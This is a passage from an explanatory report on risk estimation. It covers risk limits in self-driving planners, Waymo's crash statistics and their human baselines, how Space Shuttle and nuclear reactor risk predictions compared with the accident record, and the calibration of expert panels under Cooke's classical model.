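The planner also has a risk limit. It rejects any path above the limit if a path below it exists. If none exists, it takes the path with the lowest risk cost. With a limit of one in 10 million, a simulated car stayed behind a scooter that it would otherwise have overtaken in heavy oncoming traffic. Across the 2,000 scenarios, a limit of one in 100,000 cut the total harm from 15.2 to 12.0, but a stricter limit of one in a million cut it only to 12.7. Geisslinger attributes this difference to slowing down or stopping, which can cause accidents when nobody else reacts.

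The limit of one in 10 million applies to a plan that looks only two seconds ahead. A car that spent every moment at that limit would seriously injure someone about once in 5,600 hours, or 170,000 miles at 30 miles per hour. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, puts the rate for human drivers on the same streets at about one crash with a serious injury in 5 million miles. Most plans carry far less risk than the limit allows, but the limit doesn't ensure that.

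### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed a way to avoid some of these weights in 2019. Their "rulebook" ranks the rules a car should follow and scores how badly a path breaks each one. The car compares paths by the most important rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. If "don't hit people" ranks above "stay in your lane", the car can cross the line to miss a cyclist, and nobody has to decide how many lane departures are as bad as an injury. Designers can also leave two rules unranked if they can't agree on an order.

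A strict ranking works badly when the top rule concerns a probability. The chance of hitting someone is never exactly zero, and any reduction in it, however small, outranks everything below. The car would accept an hour's delay to lower the risk from 1.1 to 1.0 in a billion, and might never set off. One remedy is to ignore risks below some threshold, but somebody then has to choose that risk limit. Geisslinger's planner partly does this, sorting paths by whether they meet the limit before it applies any weights. Rulebooks are therefore more useful for harms that people can rank with confidence, such as an injury and a scratched door, than for comparing two ways of endangering people.

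### How many miles a test needs

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and the rule of three gives the distance by dividing three by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed more than 12 years to cover it.

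Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a similar argument from different numbers. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours. At their assumed speed of 30 miles per hour, that is one per 30 million miles, about three times the rate Kalra and Paddock used. They also assumed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer, which gives a risk limit of one death per billion hours.

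This limit comes partly from aviation standards, where it covers only a single failure condition. Applying it to every death the car might cause makes it much stricter.

Testing that limit would take about 30 billion miles by their estimate, or 90 billion by the rule of three, and the testing would have to start over whenever a programmer changed the driving software. They propose to prove that the car's decisions are safe and to test only its sensors, using about 100,000 hours of recordings. That much testing is enough only if at least two sensing systems can detect each object and they fail independently. Fog or darkness could prevent this.

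The limit could also come from a survey. He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, suggest that self-driving cars would be ready for large-scale use once their crash rate is proven to be below 5 in 10 million "per population", because half the respondents in an earlier survey would accept that rate. Comparing a limit per person with one per hour or per mile requires knowing how much people travel.

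### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
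| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first row rests on about 183 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The last rests on about three, against an expected 58. With so few, chance alone allows a true reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%, and one more crash would have lowered the figure from 95% to 93%. Earlier results were close to this. The reduction in serious crashes was 92% in Waymo's update at 170 million miles and 94% in the one that Waymo (2026) published at 220 million, and the reduction in injury crashes was 82% both times. (Each total includes the earlier miles, so these aren't independent confirmations.)

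Some of the cars drive empty, so no occupant could be hurt. That probably explains little of the difference, because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and the reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is just as large.

### Choosing the human baseline

The percentage reductions depend as much on the human benchmark as on the robotaxis' own crash rate. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. Measured against the Phoenix benchmark, the San Francisco reduction would be 66%.

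Waymo adjusts for this by giving more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

An analyst can also get the wrong answer by counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. If it were compared with the 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look nearly twice as dangerous.

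Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies have to report even minor ones. Waymo uses a government estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, and raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The correction is a national average, and under-reporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so its cars probably look slightly worse on those measures than they are.

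Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization, accounted for under-reporting of human crashes by removing robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported to the police, rather than by adding missing human crashes (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). They first discarded duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, then judged each remaining report by its damage and injuries. They counted a deployed airbag as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

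Only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes across all companies passed this test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. If the researchers had judged twice as many of Waymo's crashes to be reportable, the reduction would have been only 36%. For injury crashes, they found a reduction of 81%, very close to the figure Waymo got with a different method, but both figures rely on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied.

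The results for single cities are less stable. IIHS found that Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. No one can calculate such rates for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their driverless mileage. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), researchers want robotaxi reports to use the same injury scales as other federal crash databases, which would remove some of the guesswork.

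### From injuries to deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would die in 271 million miles of human driving. Their test requires 275 million miles without a death, and a single death raises the distance needed for the same confidence to about 435 million miles.

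Even a record without deaths wouldn't settle the comparison with the national rate, which includes freeways and country roads. Waymo's published comparison covers only city streets, in cities without much snow. Each new type of road requires separate evidence. If human drivers have one serious crash per 10 million miles on a certain freeway, a robotaxi would have to drive 30 million miles there without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse.

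Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, but the percentage reduction in injury crashes can't be assumed to apply to deaths. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in rear-end collisions. The overall reduction of 82% depends on the mix of crashes that injure people on city streets. Fatal crashes more often involve high speeds, drunk drivers and people without seat belts, so the reduction in deaths could be larger or smaller than 82%.

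Waymo expects its cars to greatly reduce fatal crashes, because they are designed not to speed and can't be drunk or distracted. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software can avoid the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but the study couldn't include fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

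## Predicted and actual accident rates of the Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two Shuttles, each with its crew of seven. Three commercial nuclear power stations have had accidents that melted a reactor core. Analysts estimated the probability of such disasters before most of them happened, so we can compare the estimates with the record. Most of the estimates were too low, and NASA management's estimate for the Shuttle was off by a factor of more than a thousand.

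### Estimates of the Shuttle's risk

The table's estimates for the early 1980s, 1983, 1995 and 1998 come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) and a longer version of that paper. The two for 1986 come from the official investigation of the first Shuttle loss, and the last two come from NASA's overview of its 2009 assessment.

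| Date | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Consultants' engineering judgement |
| 1983 | 1 in 35 | Similar method, with more use of failure records |
| 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | NASA management |
| 1986 | About 1 in 100 | NASA's working engineers |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | PRA of the propulsion and three other systems |
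| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Unpublished PRA, also limited |
| 2006 | 1 in 67 | Full PRA |
| 2009 | 1 in 85 | Full PRA, updated |

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the first loss, that of Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he points out that if the risk of loss were 1 in 100,000 per launch, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

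NASA officials set aside the failure record of earlier rockets because those rockets carried no people. They wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If they meant that it ought to be, they were using a risk limit as an estimate.

The engineers' figure was much closer to the rocket record. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for the design faults that show up in a rocket's first few flights and suggested 1 in 50 for a mature rocket, or slightly better than 1 in 100 with special care. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so a risk of 1 in 100 for each would mean about 1 in 50 per flight.

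Feynman also estimated the risk from undiscovered faults in the main engines. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, in tests and in flight, and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 times in the first half of that period and three in the second. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per flight, which gives a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per flight. Three engines would triple that, but the Shuttle could survive some engine failures, so Feynman settled on a risk of at least 1 in 500 for the whole flight. Management put the engine risk at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall center at 1 in 300.

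The flight record rules out management's overall estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that risk, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. But two losses are too few to show which of the more realistic estimates is closest. The 95% confidence interval for the average risk runs from 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, which includes both the 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 and the 1998 estimate of 1 in 234.

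### NASA's later estimate for the first flight

An average over 135 flights also hides changes in the risk. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts adjusted their latest risk model to match the Shuttle's design at earlier dates and recalculated the risk. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk fell in steps, but hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

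Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, cites Hamlin's paper for a risk of 1 in 12 on the first flight and 1 in 90 on the 133rd. Benjamin and colleagues also credit Hamlin with the 1 in 12. Seven months before Hamlin presented the paper, press accounts put the risk on the first flights at 1 in 9. One of these, Pearlman's *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (2011), repeats a newspaper report about an internal NASA study.

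According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk rose by about 80% in the late 1990s, when NASA followed a federal directive to stop using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank. More foam then came off during launch and hit the Shuttle. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing, and hot gas entered through it when the Shuttle returned to Earth. Repairs and new procedures after that accident cut the risk by about 35%.

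The early figures look high compared with the flight record. If every flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the first 24 would have had only an 8% chance of all returning safely. If the first 25 flights had that risk and the other 110 had the final 1 in 90, we would expect 3.7 losses. The chance of two or fewer would be about 28%, so the record neither refutes nor confirms the estimates.

The later assessments are just as hard to confirm. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, estimate a risk of 1 in 85 per flight, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They say this agrees well with the two losses in the first 129 flights, or 1 in 65. But their estimate is for the Shuttle as repaired after Columbia, and both losses came before those repairs. NASA flew the repaired Shuttles 22 times without a loss, which shows only that the risk was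 below about 1 in 8 per flight, at 95% confidence.

When the press reported the early risks in 2011, the Shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, said there had been no way to know them at the time. Nobody could have justified a figure of exactly 1 in 12 in 1981. But by 1983 a consultant had estimated the risk at 1 in 35, partly from failure records, and nothing in those records supported 1 in 100,000.

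### Rerunning the model without the accidents

Benjamin and colleagues wanted to know how much risk a careful assessment would have missed before the accidents. They started from the model's total risk for the first flight, which was 8.3%, or 1 in 12. They replaced the model's inputs for debris during launch and booster failure with the values NASA used near the end of the programme, about 1 in 940 for debris and 1 in 1,500 for the boosters. The total fell to 2.4%, or 1 in 42.

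Benjamin and colleagues treat the second total as the risk that analysts could have calculated without the lessons of the two accidents. They call the difference between the totals "unknown and underappreciated" risk. They repeated the calculation for later flights and found that just before Challenger's last launch, the Shuttle's 25th flight, the total risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have given. Before the 87th flight, the ratio was still about three.

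Before the two accidents, engineers already knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold and that foam from the tank could damage the Shuttle. They underestimated both risks, partly because earlier flights had returned safely. Before Challenger's last flight, NASA officials noted that hot gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of the depth at which it failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the O-rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

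The factor of five is uncertain because nobody carried out a detailed PRA before the 25th flight. The replacement values describe redesigned boosters and improved foam, and an analyst in 1981 might have chosen very different values. The method also includes only hazards that the accidents revealed, so both totals could be too low if the Shuttle had another serious weakness that never caused a loss.

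NASA added software errors to the Shuttle's PRA very late. It did so after an analysis by Orr, who worked on the Shuttle's flight software. Software was not among the ten largest risks in the 2009 assessment, but in Hamlin's 2011 paper software errors were the sixth-largest risk on the 133rd flight, at 1 in 4,400.

In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding attribute much of the optimism in the earlier assessments to the omission of human causes, such as inadequate testing. The 2009 assessment did include some human error, putting the risk from crew mistakes during the return to Earth at 1 in 1,220. But a model of crew mistakes doesn't cover management decisions, such as accepting a damaged seal because the last flight survived one.

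### A safety margin for missing risks

Benjamin and colleagues propose that developers of a new system leave a margin between the calculated risk and the risk limit. They define a margin ratio, which is the unknown and underappreciated risk divided by the calculated risk. A system passes if

`calculated risk ≤ risk limit / (1 + margin ratio)`

With a limit of 1 in 200 and a margin ratio of 4, the calculated risk must be no more than 1 in 1,000. They suggest these ratios:

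| Margin ratio | When to use it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, familiar technology | Delta rocket |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure and cost at least as important as safety, or new technology with safety first | Atlas rocket, and the Shuttle if NASA had made its post-Columbia improvements earlier |
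| About 4 | Strong time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, new technology | Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, technology far beyond experience | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

The case for some margin is strong. For 19 launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches up to 1999. NASA's safety advisory panel warned in its report for 2014 that the actual risk of the agency's next crewed rocket and capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights, and recommended a "healthy margin".

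The particular ratios have much weaker support. Most rows rest on one kind of rocket. Most of those rockets never had a PRA, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer from the failure record what one would have found. They acknowledge that other methods give significantly different failure rates for the early flights. The Delta row doesn't match their own analysis either, which found almost no hidden risk in Delta's early flights and would therefore suggest a ratio near 0. (Delta's designers had already replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket.)

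To choose a row, a developer also has to judge its own time pressure and priorities. Few developers will admit that they put the schedule ahead of safety, especially if admitting it makes their risk limit five times harder to meet. Carmakers have a similar reason to choose low hazard ratings.

The margin is also supposed to shrink with experience. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a curve in which the total risk halves about every 40 flights. On that curve, the Shuttle's risk would have fallen by a third before Challenger's last launch, but Hamlin found it had barely changed. Successful flights reduce the risk only if engineers use them to find and fix faults, and a change like the new foam process can undo years of improvement.

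Estimating hidden risk by multiplying the calculated risk by a fixed ratio can also overstate the benefit of a repair. Suppose a rocket has a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 and a hidden risk of 4 in 1,000, for a total of 5 in 1,000. Engineers then halve the calculated risk by replacing a faulty valve. With a fixed ratio of 4, the estimated total falls to 2.5 in 1,000, but if the new valve does nothing about the hidden faults, the true total is 4.5 in 1,000. Benjamin and colleagues reply that repairs often protect against more than the fault that prompted them. For example, inspecting the Shuttle in orbit could reveal damage from meteoroids as well as from foam. They accept that this argument fails for narrow repairs.

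Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, estimate a new rocket's chance of failure from past launches instead. Among new or heavily modified American launch vehicles from experienced developers, 15 of 151 first and second flights failed, or about 1 in 10. To allow for differences in design, they calculate separate failure rates for parts such as engines, electronics and stage separation, then combine the rates for the parts a new rocket will have. They estimate that a hypothetical rocket with seven engines and boosters has about a 1 in 7.5 chance of failing on its first flight.

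Cross and Vesely then give credit for proven parts and good testing by taking a weighted average of the early failure rate and the PRA's estimate. Suppose the PRA gives an engine a failure probability of 1 in 500, and the record of new engines gives 1 in 50. A 12% weight on the record gives about 1 in 240, and a 50% weight gives about 1 in 90. Analysts still have to choose the weight, but they choose it part by part, which is an advantage over a margin ratio because a reviewer can ask what evidence supports the credit given to each engine.

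### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full PRA of nuclear power. A team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two American plants with fault trees and event trees. They estimated that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year.

A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC and reported in 1978. They supported the method and wanted the NRC to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in them. They blamed sparse data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a common cause.

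The study's estimates of common-cause failures could depend heavily on a convention. Suppose two pumps each fail one time in 100. They fail together one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, and one time in 100 if every fault affects both. In some cases where the true figure was unknown, the analysts took the geometric mean of the two extremes, which here is one in 1,000. The true probability could be ten times higher or lower. The NRC's later study of five plants, NUREG-1150, relied on panels of experts for many of its most uncertain inputs.

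In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings and withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, about half the core melted in one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### Comparing the prediction with three accidents

Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,080 reactor-years, with one core-melt accident per 5,000 reactor-years or so. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the actual risk was 4 to 10 times the predicted one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. The factor of 4 comes from the full record through 2012. The factor of 10 comes from the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, or one accident in 2,000.

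The world's reactors have now operated for more than 20,000 reactor-years, and no commercial plant has had a core melt since Fukushima. This lowers the factor to about three.

| Accidents counted | Rate per reactor-year | Ratio to the prediction | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 1.2 to 36 |
| Three in 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 0.8 to 12 |
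| Three in 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 | 0.6 to 9 |
| One in about 5,000 in the United States | 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 0.1 to 22 |

The first row exaggerates the early risk because the count stops soon after an accident. Choosing the end date after seeing the data can make almost any accident rate look high.

The result also depends on what counts as an accident. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once because a single earthquake and tsunami started it, but three reactor cores melted there. Counting each core separately gives five accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, five times the prediction. The Reactor Safety Study gave a probability per reactor, which is a good reason to count cores, but the three Fukushima meltdowns weren't independent, so the usual confidence intervals wouldn't apply. Including the 1969 and 1980 accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, in which a few fuel elements partially melted,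 would raise the rate further.

When predicted and observed accident rates differ by a factor of three or four, reactors can meet a safety target on the predicted rate and miss it on the observed one. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is one event per 10,000 reactor-years. The predicted rate is half the benchmark, and the observed rate is 1.5 times the benchmark.

### Whether the predictions can be defended

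Three accidents are a very small sample. If the true rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, as the reactor study predicted, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 4% in 15,080 reactor-years and 8% in 20,000. The three accidents are therefore evidence against the prediction, but they aren't conclusive. They are also consistent with a true rate nine times the predicted one.

They can also object that the study covered only American reactors. Chernobyl had a Soviet design very different from both plants the team analysed, and leaving it out reduces the worldwide ratio to about two. However, Fukushima's reactors had an American design, and the American record alone gives a ratio of four, although that rests on one accident. So differences in design explain at most some of the gap.

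Reactors have also improved. After Three Mile Island, for example, operators got clearer instruments in the control room. In the roughly 16,000 reactor-years since the first 4,000, there has been one accident, which is close to the predicted rate. But even if the risk had never changed, there would be about a 10% chance that at least two of the three accidents would fall in the first fifth of the record. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the repairs rather than the accident record.

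Benjamin and colleagues defend the study differently, arguing that it was roughly right about the risks it included. They say that Three Mile Island depended on poor control-room instruments that the study hadn't considered, and that Chernobyl resulted from operators' actions that risk analyses of the time didn't cover. That leaves Fukushima as the only accident from a known risk, a rate of one in about 15,000 reactor-years. One accident is weak evidence for a rate, and Benjamin and colleagues admit that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too. If it was, none of the three accidents came from a known risk.

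The comparison is even harder for newer designs. Manufacturers of some recent reactors calculate a core damage frequency below one in a million per year. By the rule of three, testing that claim would take 3 million reactor-years without an accident, or 7,500 years with 400 reactors. The number therefore has to come from a calculation, as with the billion-hour limit for airliners.

### Finding weaknesses without predicting the total

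Many analysts say that a PRA is more useful for finding the weakest parts of a system than for predicting its total risk. For example, when regulators were concentrating on the sudden break of a large pipe, the Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open after a routine disturbance, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

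The Shuttle gives less support to this view. Using the figures that Benjamin and colleagues consider knowable before the accidents, debris and booster failures made up about 7% of the risk on the first flight. In the model that includes the accidents' lessons, they made up about 73%. An engineer who set priorities from the first figures would have worked mostly on other hazards. A ranking is reliable only if the errors are similar in size for every hazard, and here they were largest for the two hazards that destroyed Shuttles.

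The rankings also changed quickly once analysts had more information. In 2006 launch debris was the largest estimated risk, at 1 in 250. By 2009 it had fallen to third, at 1 in 840, because less foam was coming off the tank and crews could inspect and repair damage in orbit or wait for rescue. Hamlin and colleagues ranked meteoroids and orbital debris first, at 1 in 277. They also found that the wing panels were easier to damage than the earlier assessment had assumed, which would have roughly doubled the estimated meteoroid risk without the new inspections and the chance of rescue.

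In a narrower study in 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the tiles that protected the Shuttle from heat and identified insulation falling from the fuel tank as a hazard to them. They estimated that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failures. The foam insulation that fatally damaged Columbia 13 years later hit the front edge of the wing, which had panels of a different material that the study didn't cover.

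## How expert panels score on questions with known answers

Analysts often ask experts to estimate numbers that nobody has measured. For example, a reactor's risk model may require the pressure at which a containment building would burst, and engineers have tested too few buildings to failure to know. Such estimates usually can't be checked, but analysts can test the same experts on questions whose answers the experts don't know and the analysts either know or will soon learn. More than 100 panels have answered such questions. In the better-documented panels, about three quarters of the experts gave probabilities that fitted the true answers badly.

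### From the question to the combined estimate

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, advise analysts to work out which uncertain inputs matter to the decision before choosing what to ask a panel, because a panel takes a lot of time.

Analysts then choose the experts, usually based on their publications and colleagues' recommendations. Neither predicts well who will state probabilities accurately. Colson and Cooke review studies in which experts' rankings of one another matched experience and publication records, but not performance on test questions.

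Each question needs a single meaning and an answer that someone could measure, at least in principle. Instead of "How reliable is this valve?", a panel could be asked "If operators try to open this valve 1,000 times, how often will it stay shut?" Experts can help with the wording. The experts on the panel described in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* revised several of the questions before answering them.

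Experts usually answer with three percentiles. An expert who gives 1, 4 and 20 for the valve thinks the true number is equally likely to be above or below 4 and has a 90% chance of being between 1 and 20.

NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of five nuclear plants, made this kind of procedure a standard part of risk assessment. The NRC's 1975 reactor study had already revealed large differences between experts. For NUREG-1150, panels of experts trained in probability and studied and discussed the evidence. Each expert then gave estimates separately, and the analysts averaged the resulting distributions with equal weights. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that the experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years. The analysts didn't use test questions, so they couldn't measure whether some experts deserved more weight than others.

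The result also depends on how analysts average the experts' answers. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives a range of about 0 to 11, which spans both experts' estimates. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report that 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

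### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The main procedures differ in how much the experts influence one another and in who produces the final estimate.

| Procedure | Contact between experts | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | A facilitator circulates anonymous summaries over several rounds | Consensus, or a summary of the last round |
| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | Experts answer privately, then discuss their answers | One distribution that the group agrees on |
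| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Experts answer privately, discuss, then revise privately | An average of the revised answers |
| Classical model | Experts may discuss the questions, but answer separately | An average weighted by scores on test questions |

Discussion can correct a misread question or bring in evidence that only one expert knew about. It can also give the most confident person too much influence, which Delphi's anonymity is meant to prevent. If experts still disagree after the last Delphi round, analysts can average their answers, so *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* is too harsh on Delphi when it objects that committees and Delphi panels try to remove uncertainty by making people agree.

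Agreement is weak evidence that a panel is right. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke 2025) examined 40 panels for agreement about which 90% ranges captured the true value. The experts who agreed most with the others tended to score better in panels with good average calibration and worse in panels with poor calibration.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed the classical model in 1988. It gives each expert a calibration score and an information score, and multiplies the two to get that expert's weight.

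An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of true values should fall below the lowest percentile, 45% in each of the middle bins and 5% above the highest. The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern:

`C = P( χ²₃ ≥ 2N · Σ s_k · ln(s_k / p_k) )`

Here `N` is the number of test questions, `p_k` is the expected share of true values in bin *k*, and `s_k` is the observed share. The sum grows as the observed shares get further from the expected ones. `χ²₃` is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large the total would be by chance. A score near 1 means a good fit, and a score near 0 means a well-calibrated expert would rarely do so badly.

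Suppose an expert answers ten questions and only five true values fall inside the 90% ranges. A well-calibrated expert has a 10% chance of missing each one, so the chance of five or more misses is

`Σ C(10,k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(10−k), for k from 5 to 10`

which is about 0.16%. (`C(10,k)` is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of ten.) The calibration score also depends on where the values fall. If two are below the range, three above, and the other five split three and two between the middle bins, the score is 0.014. If all five misses are above the range, it drops to 0.0006, because the expert's estimates are also too low. The score differs from 0.16% because it uses all four bins, and because the chi-squared distribution is only approximate for ten questions.

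A second expert has one true value above the range and the other nine split five and four. That gives a score of 0.68.

An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones:

`I = average over questions of Σ p_k · ln(p_k / r_k)`

For each question, the analysts take the smallest range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extend it by 10% at each end. `r_k` is the fraction of this wider range that bin *k* covers. If the wider range runs from 0 to 100, the first expert, with percentiles of 30, 40 and 55, gets an information score of 0.97. The second, with 20, 40 and 70, gets 0.39.

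If the experts' other answers are similar, the products are 0.014 × 0.97, or about 0.014, for the first expert and 0.68 × 0.39, or about 0.27, for the second, so the second expert gets 95% of the weight. Halving the width of the ranges more than doubled the first expert's information score, but the first expert's calibration score was almost 50 times lower than the second's. Colson and Cooke report that within real panels, information scores usually vary by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude.

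The model also gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. Analysts choose the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions, which often leaves very few experts with any weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 panels, and in 15 of them a single expert received all the weight.

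### How well calibrated the experts were

In 2008 Cooke and Louis Goossens published the data from 45 panels, each with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 test questions. The early panels varied greatly in design, so later analyses have concentrated on panels held since 2006.

Colson and Cooke's 33 panels included 320 experts who answered all their test questions. Only 87 of them, or 27%, had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. About a fifth of the panels had no expert above 0.05. When Cooke and colleagues extended the data to 49 panels and 530 experts, about three quarters of the experts still scored below 0.05. In 2025, Cooke counted 107 panels, old and new, with an average of 11 experts and 14 test questions.

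Seniority didn't guarantee a good score. In a panel on hip fractures in elderly patients, described in *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, only two of the nine participants scored above 0.05, and both were surgeons still in training. Together they received 93% of the performance-based weight. The estimated chance of death within 30 days ranged from 20.7% to 62.7% across the cases with equal weights, and from 11.9% to 50.8% with performance weights.

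Some low scores may be bad luck, because the calibration score assumes that the test questions are independent. If ten questions ask about this year's wheat harvest in ten neighbouring regions, one unexpected drought may make every expert look badly calibrated. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated experts whose probabilities were exactly right. When the questions were related, up to 68% of these experts scored below 0.05, although only 5% should have. In three real social-science panels, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

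Dependence of that size can't explain all the poor results. Counting ten questions as five halves the total in the calibration formula. A score of 0.0001 then becomes about 0.014 and one of 0.001 becomes about 0.043, so both stay below 0.05. Even with this correction, at least a third of the experts in the 33 panels would fail.

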